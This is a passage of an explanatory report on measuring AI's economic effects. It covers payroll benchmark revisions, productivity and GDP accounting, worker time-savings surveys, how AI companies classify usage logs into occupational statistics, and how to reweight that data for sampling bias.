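The highest and lowest estimates are 88,000 jobs apart, but all of them fall within the survey's margin of error, about 130,000 jobs either side of the first estimate. The third estimate used the most employer reports, yet it was further from the final figure than the first was.

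A revision to one month's job count hardly affects measured productivity. The difference between a gain of 187,000 jobs and a gain of 148,000 is less than 0.03% of all payroll jobs. Errors become important when they go in the same direction month after month.

### Business openings and closures

One likely source of such errors is the way BLS handles businesses that have just opened or closed. It draws the payroll survey's sample from unemployment insurance records, which don't list a new business until 7 to 9 months after the month being measured. Manning and Mance estimate that bringing a new firm into the survey takes at least a year. Businesses that have closed rarely answer the survey, and BLS often can't confirm the closure before its deadline.

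BLS fills the gap with its birth-death model. It first assumes that businesses that stop answering the survey changed their employment at the same rate as similar businesses that did answer. The count therefore includes some jobs that no longer exist, which roughly offset the jobs the survey misses at new businesses. BLS then uses a statistical forecast to estimate the remaining difference, based on the pattern of openings and closures over the previous five years. If fewer businesses open than that pattern predicts, the forecast adds too many jobs every month until the benchmark revision removes the excess.

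AI could also disturb the pattern. If new companies started with fewer employees because software did part of the work, a forecast based on the previous five years would overestimate how many jobs they created.

In December 2025, BLS announced in *Upcoming Changes to the Establishment Survey Birth-Death Model* (2025) that it would start adding current survey responses to the forecast every month, beginning with the data for January 2026. It had already used this method for April to October 2024. The change should make the model respond faster when business formation slows. But it makes the forecast depend more on the employers that respond, so nonresponse bias could affect both the forecast and the survey estimates.

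The change also altered the pattern of job growth within the year. Employ America's *Labor Market Recap February 2026* (2026) reports that, before seasonal adjustment, the model subtracted 61,000 jobs in January 2026, compared with 105,000 a year earlier, and added 90,000 in February, compared with 136,000. Seasonal adjustment allows for the usual large drop in January and rebound in February, so a smaller swing appears as a strong January followed by a weak February. Reported employment in private education and health care rose by 129,000 in January and fell by 34,000 in February, although a strike by 33,000 workers at the health company Kaiser also lowered the February figure. Anyone who finds a sudden change in employment in early 2026 should check whether the new model caused it before attributing it to AI.

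### Benchmark revisions

Every February, BLS makes the benchmark revision for the previous March. It phases the correction in over the 11 months before that March and recalculates the 9 months after it, so 21 months of published figures change at once.

The benchmark lowered the job count for March 2024 by 598,000, according to Sheehan's *March 2026 preliminary benchmark revision for US payrolls -79,000* (2026). The correction for March 2025 was larger. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first estimated it at 911,000 jobs in September 2025, and its *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) put the final figure at 862,000. That was 0.5% of all payroll jobs, compared with an average correction of 0.2% over the previous ten years. News reports also used 898,000, which is the same correction after seasonal adjustment. In its jobs report of February 11, 2026, BLS also cut its estimate of job growth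 during 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000.

The preliminary correction for March 2026 lowers the job count by only 79,000, or 0.1%. BLS will publish the final figure in February 2027. Even this small revision removed more than a third of the year's job growth, leaving gains of only about 11,000 jobs a month, according to a news report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd.

For research on AI, corrections to individual industries can matter more than the correction to the total. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) adds 87,000 jobs, or 3%, to the count for the information industry, which includes software publishers and film studios. It adds 85,000 to finance and subtracts about 155,000 from retail. More than 35% of firms in the information industry used AI in December 2025, about twice the national rate. A researcher who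 compared industries in the payroll survey would have seen larger job losses in information than the tax records support, and could have mistaken part of the survey's error for displacement by AI.

Decker (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, finds that revisions to the payroll survey are usually small but have grown in recent years.

### How a job revision changes productivity

If a revision cuts hours worked by 0.5% and leaves output unchanged, measured productivity rises by about 0.5% (1 ÷ 0.995 = 1.005). Productivity growth averaged 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and has averaged 2.2% a year since 1947, so that rise equals roughly a quarter to a third of a normal year's growth.

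BLS phases the revision in, so it affects more than one year's growth rate. If the correction for March 2025 grew in twelve equal steps from April 2024, it lowered average employment in 2024 by about 0.16%. In line with this, BLS raised its estimate of 2024 productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points, to 3.0%, and gave the lower hours as the reason. Nearly the full 0.5% correction applied throughout 2025, which by the same rough arithmetic added about 0.3 points to that year's productivity growth.

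Revisions to output can be just as important. The table combines the BLS release with later figures from Truflation's *Labor Productivity Shows Solid Increase Despite Q4 Revisions*, Quartz (2026) and Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). The quarterly figures are annualized, meaning they show how much productivity would grow in a year at the same pace.

| Period | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Main reason for the change |
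|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, full year | 2.8% | 3.0% | Lower hours |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% | Lower hours |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% | Output growth cut from 2.6% to 1.5% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% | Output growth cut from 1.5% to 1.0% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% | GDP growth raised from 3.4% to 4.3% |

The quarterly changes look larger than they are because they are annualized. A one-point change in an annualized rate changes the level of productivity by only about 0.25%, half as much as the March 2025 benchmark did.

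### Who credited AI

In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the study of ADP's payroll records, argued in the *Financial Times* that AI's benefits had begun to appear in the productivity statistics. He estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade. His crucial evidence, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* (2026), was that BLS had revised job growth down by about 403,000 while GDP kept growing, at a rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. He described the economy as entering a "harvest phase" after years of investment in AI, according to Ma's *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (2026).

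The official figures that followed were weaker. BLS first put productivity growth in 2025 at 2.2%, then at 2.1%. It estimated that output in the nonfarm business sector, which is narrower than GDP, grew at a rate of only 1.5% in the fourth quarter. Part of the gap may come from the choice of period, since productivity in the fourth quarter was 2.5% higher than a year earlier. But neither measure shows a surge in 2025. Productivity grew 2.0% in 2023 and 3.0% in 2024, so growth slowed in 2025.

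The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* points out that building AI infrastructure had raised GDP. A new data center adds to GDP before anyone becomes more productive by using it. The article also notes that Brynjolfsson had co-founded an AI consulting firm.

The productivity figures for 2026 could support conflicting views. Productivity grew at an annualized rate of 0.3% in the first quarter, 2.1% in the second and 4.9% in the third. Over the year to the third quarter, it grew by 2.4%, close to its long-run average. Reuters suggested that the third-quarter surge could explain why employers were hiring slowly while GDP grew fast. Slow hiring and fast GDP growth are compatible with AI replacing workers, but also with fewer immigrants arriving or companies working their existing staff harder.

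In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, makes the fullest case against crediting AI for faster productivity growth. The growth rate rose from about 1.3% a year between 2013 and 2019 to 2.4% since 2022. Output grew at nearly the same pace in both periods, and almost all of the increase in productivity growth came from slower growth in hours worked. In the technology boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3% a year to about 5%.

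Luck also cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effects of adding workers and equipment or using them more intensively. The measure rose only 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labor productivity rose about 2.5%.

Growth in hours would also slow if AI were replacing workers, so the totals can't show whether AI is the cause. Luck therefore compared industries. None of six measures of AI exposure predicted which industries cut back on labor after 2022, or in which industries productivity growth sped up through 2024. The number of surplus workers an industry had kept during the pandemic did predict which industries cut back. He attributes the cutbacks to companies shedding people they had hired or kept because they expected a stronger recovery.

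This is good evidence that AI did not cause the faster growth of 2023 and 2024. It is much weaker evidence about 2026, because detailed industry productivity figures end in 2024, before many firms used AI. Luck also describes hours as falling, but BLS reports that they rose 1.1% in 2023, were unchanged in 2024 and rose 0.4% in 2025.

Productivity growth affects the federal budget. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office included productivity gains from AI in its main forecast for the first time. It estimates that a lasting change of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth would change the deficit by about $300 billion over ten years.

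### How AI enters GDP or escapes it

GDP adds up spending on final goods and services and subtracts imports. Suppose a company spends $100 million on servers for a data center, $70 million of it on imported hardware. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $70 million, so GDP rises by only $30 million. The AI investment boom therefore contributes less to US growth than the headline spending suggests.

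Sales of AI services to consumers count directly toward GDP. When a law firm buys an AI subscription, statisticians treat it as an input, like electricity. The purchase raises GDP only if the firm sells more legal services, or sells the same services using fewer other inputs.

Christos Makridis and Brynjolfsson argue in Brookings' *Counting AI* that the accounts miss much of AI's value, for three reasons:

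- Companies record much of what they spend on adapting AI, such as preparing data and redesigning work, as running costs. The accounts then show higher costs and no new asset.
- Price indexes for software are too coarse to register improvements. If a software company adds AI to a product without raising the price, and the product becomes twice as useful, measured output stays the same.
- Many AI services are free or come bundled with other products, and GDP counts only what people pay for.

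They also list costs that GDP leaves out, including greater exposure to cyberattacks and lost income for writers and artists. Their proposed remedies include separate categories for AI equipment and AI services, and price indexes adjusted for AI systems' measured performance. They also propose satellite accounts, which are supplementary tables kept alongside GDP, for work people do at home with AI's help.

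Adjusting prices for quality could greatly change measured output growth. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics*, estimate that the AI sector contributed about $250 billion to US GDP in 2025, or around 0.8%. They also estimate that the sector's quality-adjusted output grew by roughly 2,600% a year, or about 27-fold. AI's share of GDP stays small because the price of a given level of AI capability falls nearly as fast as the quantity rises.

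A standard way to calculate a sector's contribution to real growth is to multiply its average share of GDP by the logarithm of its growth factor. For a sector with an average share of 0.7% and 27-fold growth, the contribution is 0.007 × ln 27, or about 2.3 percentage points. An adjustment of this size would roughly double measured productivity growth.

That would be hard to justify, because users probably don't value this year's AI output 27 times as much as last year's. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) argues that GDP measures transactions, which depend on what buyers want as well as on what the technology can do. A technical measure of performance covers only what the technology can do.

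The 2025 revision of the international rules for national accounts lists AI as a distinct asset, though Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, think it will remain difficult to value. The US accounts still have no separate product category for AI, according to SUERF's *Measuring AI's Direct Contribution to US GDP*. They group chips, software and data services for AI with everything else those industries sell.

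### The productivity J-curve

If companies have to reorganize before they can benefit from AI, measured productivity should fall first and rise later, a pattern economists call the J-curve. Suppose a firm with 100 workers produces 100 units a year. It assigns five workers to redesign its processes around AI, and output falls to 95. Measured productivity falls 5%, because statisticians don't count the redesign as output. The next year, all 100 workers are back in production and output reaches 110. Measured productivity rises 15.8% from the previous year, although the firm is only 10% more productive than when it started.

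Kristina McElheran and colleagues found this pattern in Census Bureau data on US factories. Productivity fell after factories adopted AI for industrial uses, and older factories lost the most, but early adopters later grew faster than others. The data predate ChatGPT and cover uses such as machine vision and predicting equipment failures. Subscribing to a chatbot requires far less reorganization than adding AI to a production line, so generative AI might cause a smaller dip, or cause one mainly at companies that redesign whole workflows around it.

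The J-curve is hard to test with national data because it can explain both weak and strong productivity. Luck's finding that exposed industries did no better through 2024 could mean that AI had no effect, or that those industries were still reorganizing. We would need data on how much each industry spent on reorganizing to tell which, and the national accounts don't record that separately.

### Time savings reported by workers

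Economists can also estimate AI's effect on productivity by asking workers how much time it saves them. In November 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming asked users of generative AI how many more hours they would have needed to do the previous week's work without it. Users reported saving 5.4% of their hours. The average across all workers, including those who didn't use AI, was 1.4%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*. The researchers calculated that these savings would raise the productivity of the whole workforce by 1.1%.

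FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), a data series from the same survey, shows that the savings have since grown, from 1.6% of all work hours in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.0% in the fourth quarter and 2.2% in the first quarter of 2026.

At the 2024 ratio of productivity gains to time savings, time savings of 2.2% would raise productivity by about 1.7%. If the savings were near zero when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, that is about half a percentage point a year, or roughly half of the increase in productivity growth that Luck describes. The real effect could be smaller if workers overestimate their savings or don't use the time to produce more. It could also be larger, because the survey covers only workers' own tasks and leaves out work that AI does without a worker.

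Between early 2025 and early 2026, reported time savings from AI grew by an amount equal to 0.54% of all work hours. The benchmark revision for March 2025 corrected an error of about the same size in the job count. One such error could therefore hide a year's growth in AI time savings, or make it appear when there was none.

AI companies have published much larger estimates. In November 2025, Anthropic used its Claude model to estimate, from 100,000 conversations with users, how long each task would have taken a person working alone. By these estimates, AI cut the time by about 80%. Anthropic calculated that if AI spread through the economy over ten years, savings like these would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. Anthropic lowered the figure to roughly one point after allowing for tasks that Claude doesn't complete successfully.

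The worker survey covers what people save now, including people who never use AI, while Anthropic's figure is a projection that starts from tasks people chose to give to Claude. A conversation also doesn't record how long the user spent checking or correcting the answer afterwards.

OpenAI announced that AI models could do the professional tasks in its *GDPval* (2025) test roughly 100 times faster than experts. But after counting the time for an expert to review each answer and redo the failures, GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster, saving 11% to 28% of the time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that review time alone limits the speedup to 3.6 times, however good the answers are. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-5, but the limit remains as long as someone reads every answer.

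### Why time saved need not become output

Some of the time AI saves one worker is spent later by another. Lijo gives the example of two analysts who use AI to draft a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it off after six minutes. The second analyst appears to have saved more time, but someone else will have to find and fix the two errors.

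He proposes a break-even cost for deciding whether such a tool is worth using:

break-even cost of an error = time saved per task ÷ extra errors per task

If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes (18 ÷ 0.03), or ten hours, to fix.

GDP doesn't reflect these errors when they happen. If the client pays the same price for the brief, the analyst's measured output per hour rises when they skip the checking. The errors later take up extra hours at the client's firm, and nobody there would connect those hours with AI.

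Workers may also misjudge how much time they save. In a 2025 study by the research organization METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on real tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, though they believed afterwards that the tools had made them faster. Lijo reanalyzed the data on the 246 tasks and got a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how he averaged. Each programmer did each task only once, either with AI or without, so the share of tasks that AI sped up could have been anywhere from 3% to 82%. Programming tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask workers how much time they save.

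How researchers average their results matters for national figures too. AI can slow down most short tasks and still save time overall if it speeds up a few long ones. In an example Lijo constructs, AI makes the typical task 10.5% slower but cuts total hours by 10.4%. The total is the relevant figure for productivity because BLS divides output by all hours worked.

Even accurately measured time savings may never show up in productivity statistics. A salaried employee who finishes an hour early and reads the news has produced no more, and her employer still reports the same paid hours. Measured productivity rises only if she does more work that someone pays for, or if her employer needs fewer hours of work. Finishing a draft faster also doesn't help much if the draft then waits a week for a manager's approval.

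## How AI companies turn usage logs into economic statistics

Surveys of AI use depend on what people remember and are willing to report. AI companies can instead use their usage logs, which record what customers ask their systems to do. Since 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have published economic statistics based on these logs. Because there are millions of conversations and many contain private information, the companies use AI models to sort them into kinds of work.

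### One conversation, step by step

Suppose a woman who owns a plumbing business in Toledo, Ohio, gives Claude the name of a customer who owes her $1,840 and asks for a letter requesting payment. She finds the draft too stern and asks for a friendlier version. She copies that into her email program, rewrites the last paragraph and sends it.

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, set out the method behind the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's series of reports on how people use Claude. The method would turn the plumber's conversation into a statistic in six steps:

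1. Sample the logs. For its main analysis, Anthropic took a million conversations from one week in December 2024. All of them came from the free and Pro versions of Claude, so the sample would have missed the plumber if she had a business account.
2. Strip identifying details. An Anthropic tool called Clio has Claude summarize or label each conversation without the customer's name or other private information. Researchers see only totals for groups of conversations.
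3. Assign a task. Claude first decides whether the conversation might involve an occupational task. If so, it looks for the closest match among 19,530 tasks in O*NET, the Department of Labor's database. That list is too long for the model to read at once, so Anthropic arranged it as a tree, with 12 broad groups at the top and 474 narrower ones below. Claude picks a broad group, then a narrower one, then a task. The plumber's letter might end up under notifying customers of overdue accounts, which is work for bill collectors.
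4. Label the collaboration. Claude decides whether the user handed the task over (automation) or worked on it with the model (augmentation).
5. Add up. The conversation adds one to the count for that task and its occupation. If several occupations share a task, Anthropic splits the conversation equally among them. Later editions also count conversations by country and US state, so this one would go to Ohio.
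6. Suppress small cells. Anthropic drops any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts, which protects individuals and removes some statistical noise.

The resulting statistic includes one more bill collector's task in Ohio, although no bill collector was involved. Handa and colleagues found that 23% of the conversations left after step 3 had nothing to do with the user's work. Most of these still matched an occupational task, so a conversation in which someone plans her own diet counts as a dietitian's task.

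Suppression removes the most detail from small places. If a task makes up 0.02% of conversations, a sample of a million contains about 200 of them, but a state with 30,000 conversations would have six. With the same cutoff for both, the task would disappear from the state's figures even though people there use Claude for it.

The cutoff also makes the results depend on sample size. Fifteen conversations is 0.0015% of a sample of one million, so a sample twice as large would include tasks half as common. AI would then seem to have spread to new tasks even if nobody had changed how they used it. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's January 2026 edition found Claude use in 17.2% of O*NET tasks, which is best read as a minimum.

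### How accurate the labels are

Anthropic's researchers checked 150 conversations by hand and judged Claude's label acceptable for 95.3% at the top level of the tree, 91.3% at the middle level and 86% at the level of individual tasks. This is a lenient test, because a checker who sees a plausible label may accept it without considering others.

Microsoft used a stricter check for Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues' *Working with AI* (2025), which shares only its title with Anthropic's interview study. Three researchers independently labeled the same 100 conversations with the Copilot chatbot. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the researchers averaged about 0.51 with each other and about 0.40 with the model. Tomlinson and colleagues note that two people labeling conversations for OpenAI's study scored only 0.27 on a similar exercise. People often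 disagree about what kind of work a conversation involves, so figures for broad groups of occupations are more reliable than figures for single tasks.

### Automation and augmentation

Anthropic sorts conversations into five patterns.

| Pattern | Counts as | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over the whole task with little further interaction |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Reports results, such as error messages, until the task is done |
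| Task iteration | Augmentation | Refines the work together with the model |
| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for an explanation |
| Validation | Augmentation | Asks the model to check the user's own work |

In the first paper, 43% of conversations counted as automation and 57% as augmentation. The hand check found that Claude had chosen the best of the five labels 90.7% of the time. If every mistake had moved a conversation from one group to the other in the same direction, the 43% would be off by about nine points. The real error is probably smaller, since some mislabeled conversations still land in the right group and other mistakes cancel out.

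A harder problem is telling augmentation from automation. By the 2025 definitions, the plumber's request for a friendlier letter looks like task iteration, which is augmentation. But Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) illustrates the feedback loop, a form of automation, with a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. By that example, the plumber's conversation is automation.

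The plumber also rewrote the last paragraph in her email program, where Anthropic can't see it. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that such edits could make the true share of augmentation higher than the measured share. The automation and augmentation labels also don't measure what happens to jobs. If Claude helps one bookkeeper do the work of two, the logs show augmentation, but the second bookkeeper may still lose her job.

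### What the Economic Index has found

The first paper is now mainly of historical interest. Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations made up 37.2% of conversations, although these occupations employ only about 4% of US workers. People used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations, but for three quarters or more in only 4%. In physical therapy, for example, people used Claude for research and patient education but not for hands-on treatment.

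Later editions widened the coverage:

- The September 2025 edition, Appel, McCrory and colleagues' *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, added geography and API traffic. The API is the interface through which companies build Claude into their own software, and Anthropic treats it as mostly business use.
- The January 2026 edition added five measures, which Anthropic (2026) calls "primitives". They cover the skills of the user and the model, the task's complexity, Claude's autonomy, its success, and whether the purpose was work, study or personal.
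- Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that coding was moving from the chat product to more automated use through the API. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* describes its other main finding, that people with at least six months' experience of Claude had more successful conversations, even on the same kinds of task.

Programmers have moved from Anthropic's chat product to another of its products, which makes trends hard to interpret. A researcher who followed only the chat product would see coding's share shrink and might wrongly conclude that programmers were losing interest in AI.

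Earlier editions used seven-day samples. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic sampled continuously, which let it track use by the hour. Personal conversations made up about 35% of the total on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends. Questions about tax were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. These patterns match known behavior, which is some evidence that the classifiers work.

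The June edition also classified what each conversation produced. Explanations made up 17% of the total, and documents and reports made up 15%. Most creative writing was personal, while 80% of marketing content was for work.

Its most useful finding for interpreting automation is that Claude works more autonomously in Claude Code, an agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision, than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Anthropic rated Claude's autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two thirds of that gap came from people delegating more when doing the same kind of work. The typical user who wrote a blog post in chat or Cowork went back and forth with Claude 13 times, while the typical user who wrote one in Claude Code gave a single prompt. Measured automation can therefore rise when customers switch products,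 even if they produce the same things.

Conversations about better-paid work also took more computing. Anthropic matched each work conversation to an occupation and compared the top third by pay with the bottom third. Users in the top third sent 1.53 times as many messages, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much in each reply. Anthropic thinks this looks more like AI helping workers than displacing them, because people stay involved in the most valuable tasks. The extra messages could also mean that the model made more mistakes on difficult work.

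### The survey attached to the index

In April 2026 Anthropic began a survey to learn what it couldn't learn from usage logs. It invited a random sample of Claude users and linked each respondent's answers to up to 20 of their sessions from mid-May to early June, excluding anyone with fewer than five sessions. This left about 9,700 people, of whom only 12% were women.

The survey gives the clearest evidence that the task in a conversation is a poor guide to the user's job. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but only 4% of sessions involved management tasks. Managers seem to use Claude mostly for tasks such as writing or coding, and the index counts that use as work by writers and programmers.

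Anthropic asked respondents how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. The Decoder's headline, *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, overstates the result. The article reports that 33% of respondents chose 30% to 60% of their tasks, 14% chose 60% to 90%, and about 4% chose nearly everything. So about half said at least 30%, and fewer than a fifth said at least 60%.

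One respondent in ten thought it likely that they would lose their job within a year, which Anthropic says is slightly below the normal US rate of job loss. Of those respondents, 38% gave AI as a reason. People were more worried about junior colleagues than about themselves, and over a third put a junior colleague's chance of job loss above 60%. An earlier Anthropic survey, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), also found more worry about displacement among early-career workers and people in jobs exposed to AI.

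The respondents who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. Anthropic can't rule out that this is because enthusiasts delegate more, although the result held when it controlled for how long people had used Claude. These answers are all expectations, and Anthropic would have to survey the same people again later to find out who lost a job.

### OpenAI's studies of ChatGPT

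*How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, covers the consumer version of ChatGPT from its launch to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. The sample was 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. An automated pipeline classified the conversations to protect users' privacy.

The study sorts messages into 24 topics and into three intentions: asking, doing and expressing. The plumber's request would count as doing, because she wants ChatGPT to produce something. About 27% of use was for work. Writing made up 40% of work messages, and about two thirds of writing messages were requests to change the user's own text, according to National Review. Programming was 4.2% of all messages. Even if all of those were for work, they would be about 16% of work messages, far below the share of computer tasks on Claude.

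OpenAI counts messages, while Anthropic counts conversations, so their percentages are not directly comparable. If 10 conversations about code contain 20 messages each and 90 on other topics contain two each, code accounts for 10% of the conversations but 53% of the messages.

Outside researchers have reused OpenAI's categories. *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026) applied them to conversations donated by users, following OpenAI's published definitions and classifier instructions. This method lets researchers study ChatGPT use without OpenAI's permission, but only among people willing to donate their chats.

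In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI sells to organizations, by linking its logs to job titles, industries and the finances of public companies. Their worker sample covers 1,764 organizations and 17.4 million messages. No researcher read individual messages. Total output grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about half of the growth came from firms that were already customers. Among US public companies, the median adopter had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for non-adopters.

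Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm. Yet payroll records show young people's employment falling in jobs exposed to AI. The logs can't show whether AI makes junior staff more valuable or lets firms hire fewer of them.

### Microsoft's applicability scores

Tomlinson and colleagues analyzed about 200,000 US conversations with the free Bing Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. Half were a random sample, and users had rated the other half with a thumbs up or down. Microsoft removed identifying details before the analysis.

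They used 332 broader O*NET work activities, many of which occur in several occupations, and recorded the user's goal separately from the AI's action. Someone who asks about a broken printer is solving a computer problem, while the chatbot is giving technical advice. In 40% of conversations, the two lists of activities had nothing in common. The applicability score for an occupation is:

score = sum over its activities of (covered × completion × scope × weight)

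"Covered" is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use and 0 otherwise. Completion is the share of conversations in which the AI finished the task, and scope is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. The weight is the activity's importance to the occupation. Suppose an occupation has two activities with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The first is covered, with completion of 0.8 and scope of 0.5, and the second is not. The score is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.24. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate one score for user goals and one for AI actions, then average the two.

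Media and communication workers scored 0.38, among the highest of any group, while home health aides and nursing assistants scored 0.04. Because the cutoff is a percentage, a larger sample wouldn't automatically raise these scores, though it would raise Anthropic's count of tasks. A different cutoff would change the scores, so they are better for ranking occupations than for measuring how much of a job AI can do.

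According to Tomlinson and colleagues, BLS has begun using these scores in its AI exposure categories, so those categories depend partly on what people asked a free chatbot in 2024.

The 2026 successor, *AI in the Enterprise* by Counts, Chen and colleagues, covers Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which companies use alongside Word and Outlook. Between 82% and 89% of its use was for work. Looking up information and refining text made up almost 60% of prompts. The researchers could not read any conversations and published only figures that combined at least five users from five different customers.

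### Google's ATLAS and the public data

In July 2026 Google published its own study, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues' *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*. Google removed contact details and other personal information, replaced users' identifiers, and summarized each conversation before grouping similar ones. It discarded any group with fewer than ten users. As well as using O*NET tasks, the study matched non-work conversations to activities in BLS's American Time Use Survey.

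Iscenko and colleagues found AI use in occupations that employ 88% of US workers. A few conversations can be enough to count an entire occupation, so this doesn't mean that 88% of workers use AI. In the median occupation with any use, people used AI for only 21% of tasks. Attempts to automate a task from start to finish made up less than 10% of conversations about non-routine cognitive work, such as design or testing hypotheses. Axios' *Google* (2026) notes that Anthropic found more automation, but Anthropic's definition also includes tasks that users complete over several exchanges.

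| Study | Logs | Categories | Smallest group published | Share for work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handa and colleagues | 1 million Claude conversations, December 2024 | O*NET tasks | 15 conversations from 5 accounts | 77% after removing conversations unrelated to any occupation |
| Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues | 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations, to July 2025 | 24 topics, 3 intentions | – | 27% |
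| Tomlinson and colleagues | 200,000 Bing Copilot conversations, 2024 | 332 O*NET activities | – | – |
| Counts and colleagues | 105,000 Microsoft 365 Copilot conversations, February 2026, plus separate samples of prompts | 332 O*NET activities, Microsoft's own list of intentions | 5 users from 5 customers | 82% to 89% |
| Iscenko and colleagues | 14.7 million Google AI interactions, April 2026 | O*NET tasks, time-use activities | 10 users | 14% |

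All four companies publish some results for others to use. Anthropic offers data files and a dashboard by state and occupation, last updated on June 26, 2026. Microsoft has released its scores and their components, and Google has interactive charts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on October 26, covers only personal accounts from July 2024 to September 2026. The published figures are totals and averages. Microsoft says legal and privacy obligations prevent it from releasing the conversations, so outsiders can reanalyze its figures but can't check how the model labeled a particular chat.

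### What logs add to surveys

A survey can cover only a few tasks before people stop answering, while Anthropic can sort its logs into thousands of tasks. Logs also record behavior that people would struggle to report accurately, such as how many times they revised a draft or what they asked for at 6 a.m.

These statistics also come out quickly. OpenAI published its September figures by late October. Because the same product is available in many countries, a company can apply one method to all of them, while a statistical agency would need each government's cooperation. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* has complete estimates of how use differs by age for 111 countries.

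### What logs leave out

Personal accounts usually don't identify the user's employer, so researchers can't connect the plumber's conversation to her firm's size, hiring or sales. OpenAI can do this for its Enterprise customers, but it doesn't know how many people each firm employs in each role. If analysts send a tenth of a firm's messages, they might make up a tenth of its staff or a fiftieth. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues also count firms that use only a rival's AI as non-adopters, which could hide differences between firms with and without AI.

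The logs also don't show what users do after they close the window. The plumber might have sent the letter unchanged, rewritten it completely or phoned instead. Microsoft's completion measure and users' thumbs-up ratings agree fairly well, but both cover only the answer, not what the user did with it.

Researchers also cannot tell from a conversation whether anyone's job changed. Before she had Claude, the plumber might have written such letters herself, paid a part-time bookkeeper to write them, or done nothing about late-paying customers. The logs would contain the same conversation whether or not she has since let the bookkeeper go.

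Even if logs showed that AI had taken over a task completely, employment in the occupation could still rise. Tomlinson and colleagues give the example of cash machines, which took over a core task of bank tellers. Branches became cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers went up.

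## Testing and correcting AI company data for bias

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have detailed records of what their own customers do, and economists want to use them to describe the whole workforce. Anyone who does this should check who is in the data, what changed in the product, how accurate the labels are, whether an independent source agrees, and who decides what the company publishes. It makes sense to check who is in the data first, because the later checks can't make up for missing people. If a company served only programmers, for example, economists couldn't use its data to study accountants, however accurate the labels were.

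### Who is in the data

Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, compared the occupations that appear in Claude conversations with the occupations of US workers. Computer and mathematical occupations hold 3.4% of US jobs, but their tasks account for 32% of conversations in Claude's consumer product and 52% of its business traffic. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs and account for 0.7% of conversations. A simple ratio measures the imbalance:

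representation = share of conversations ÷ share of jobs

An occupation whose share of the data equals its share of the workforce scores 1. In the consumer data, computer occupations score 9.4 (32 ÷ 3.4) and food preparation scores 0.08.

Analysts can correct a known imbalance by reweighting. Here is an invented example. Technology firms make up 70% of an AI vendor's customers, and 60% of them use AI heavily. The other 30% of customers are in other industries, and 15% of those use AI heavily. In the vendor's data, the rate of heavy use is:

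0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 15% = 46.5%

If technology firms make up only 10% of firms in the economy, the analyst gives them that weight instead:

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 15% = 19.5%

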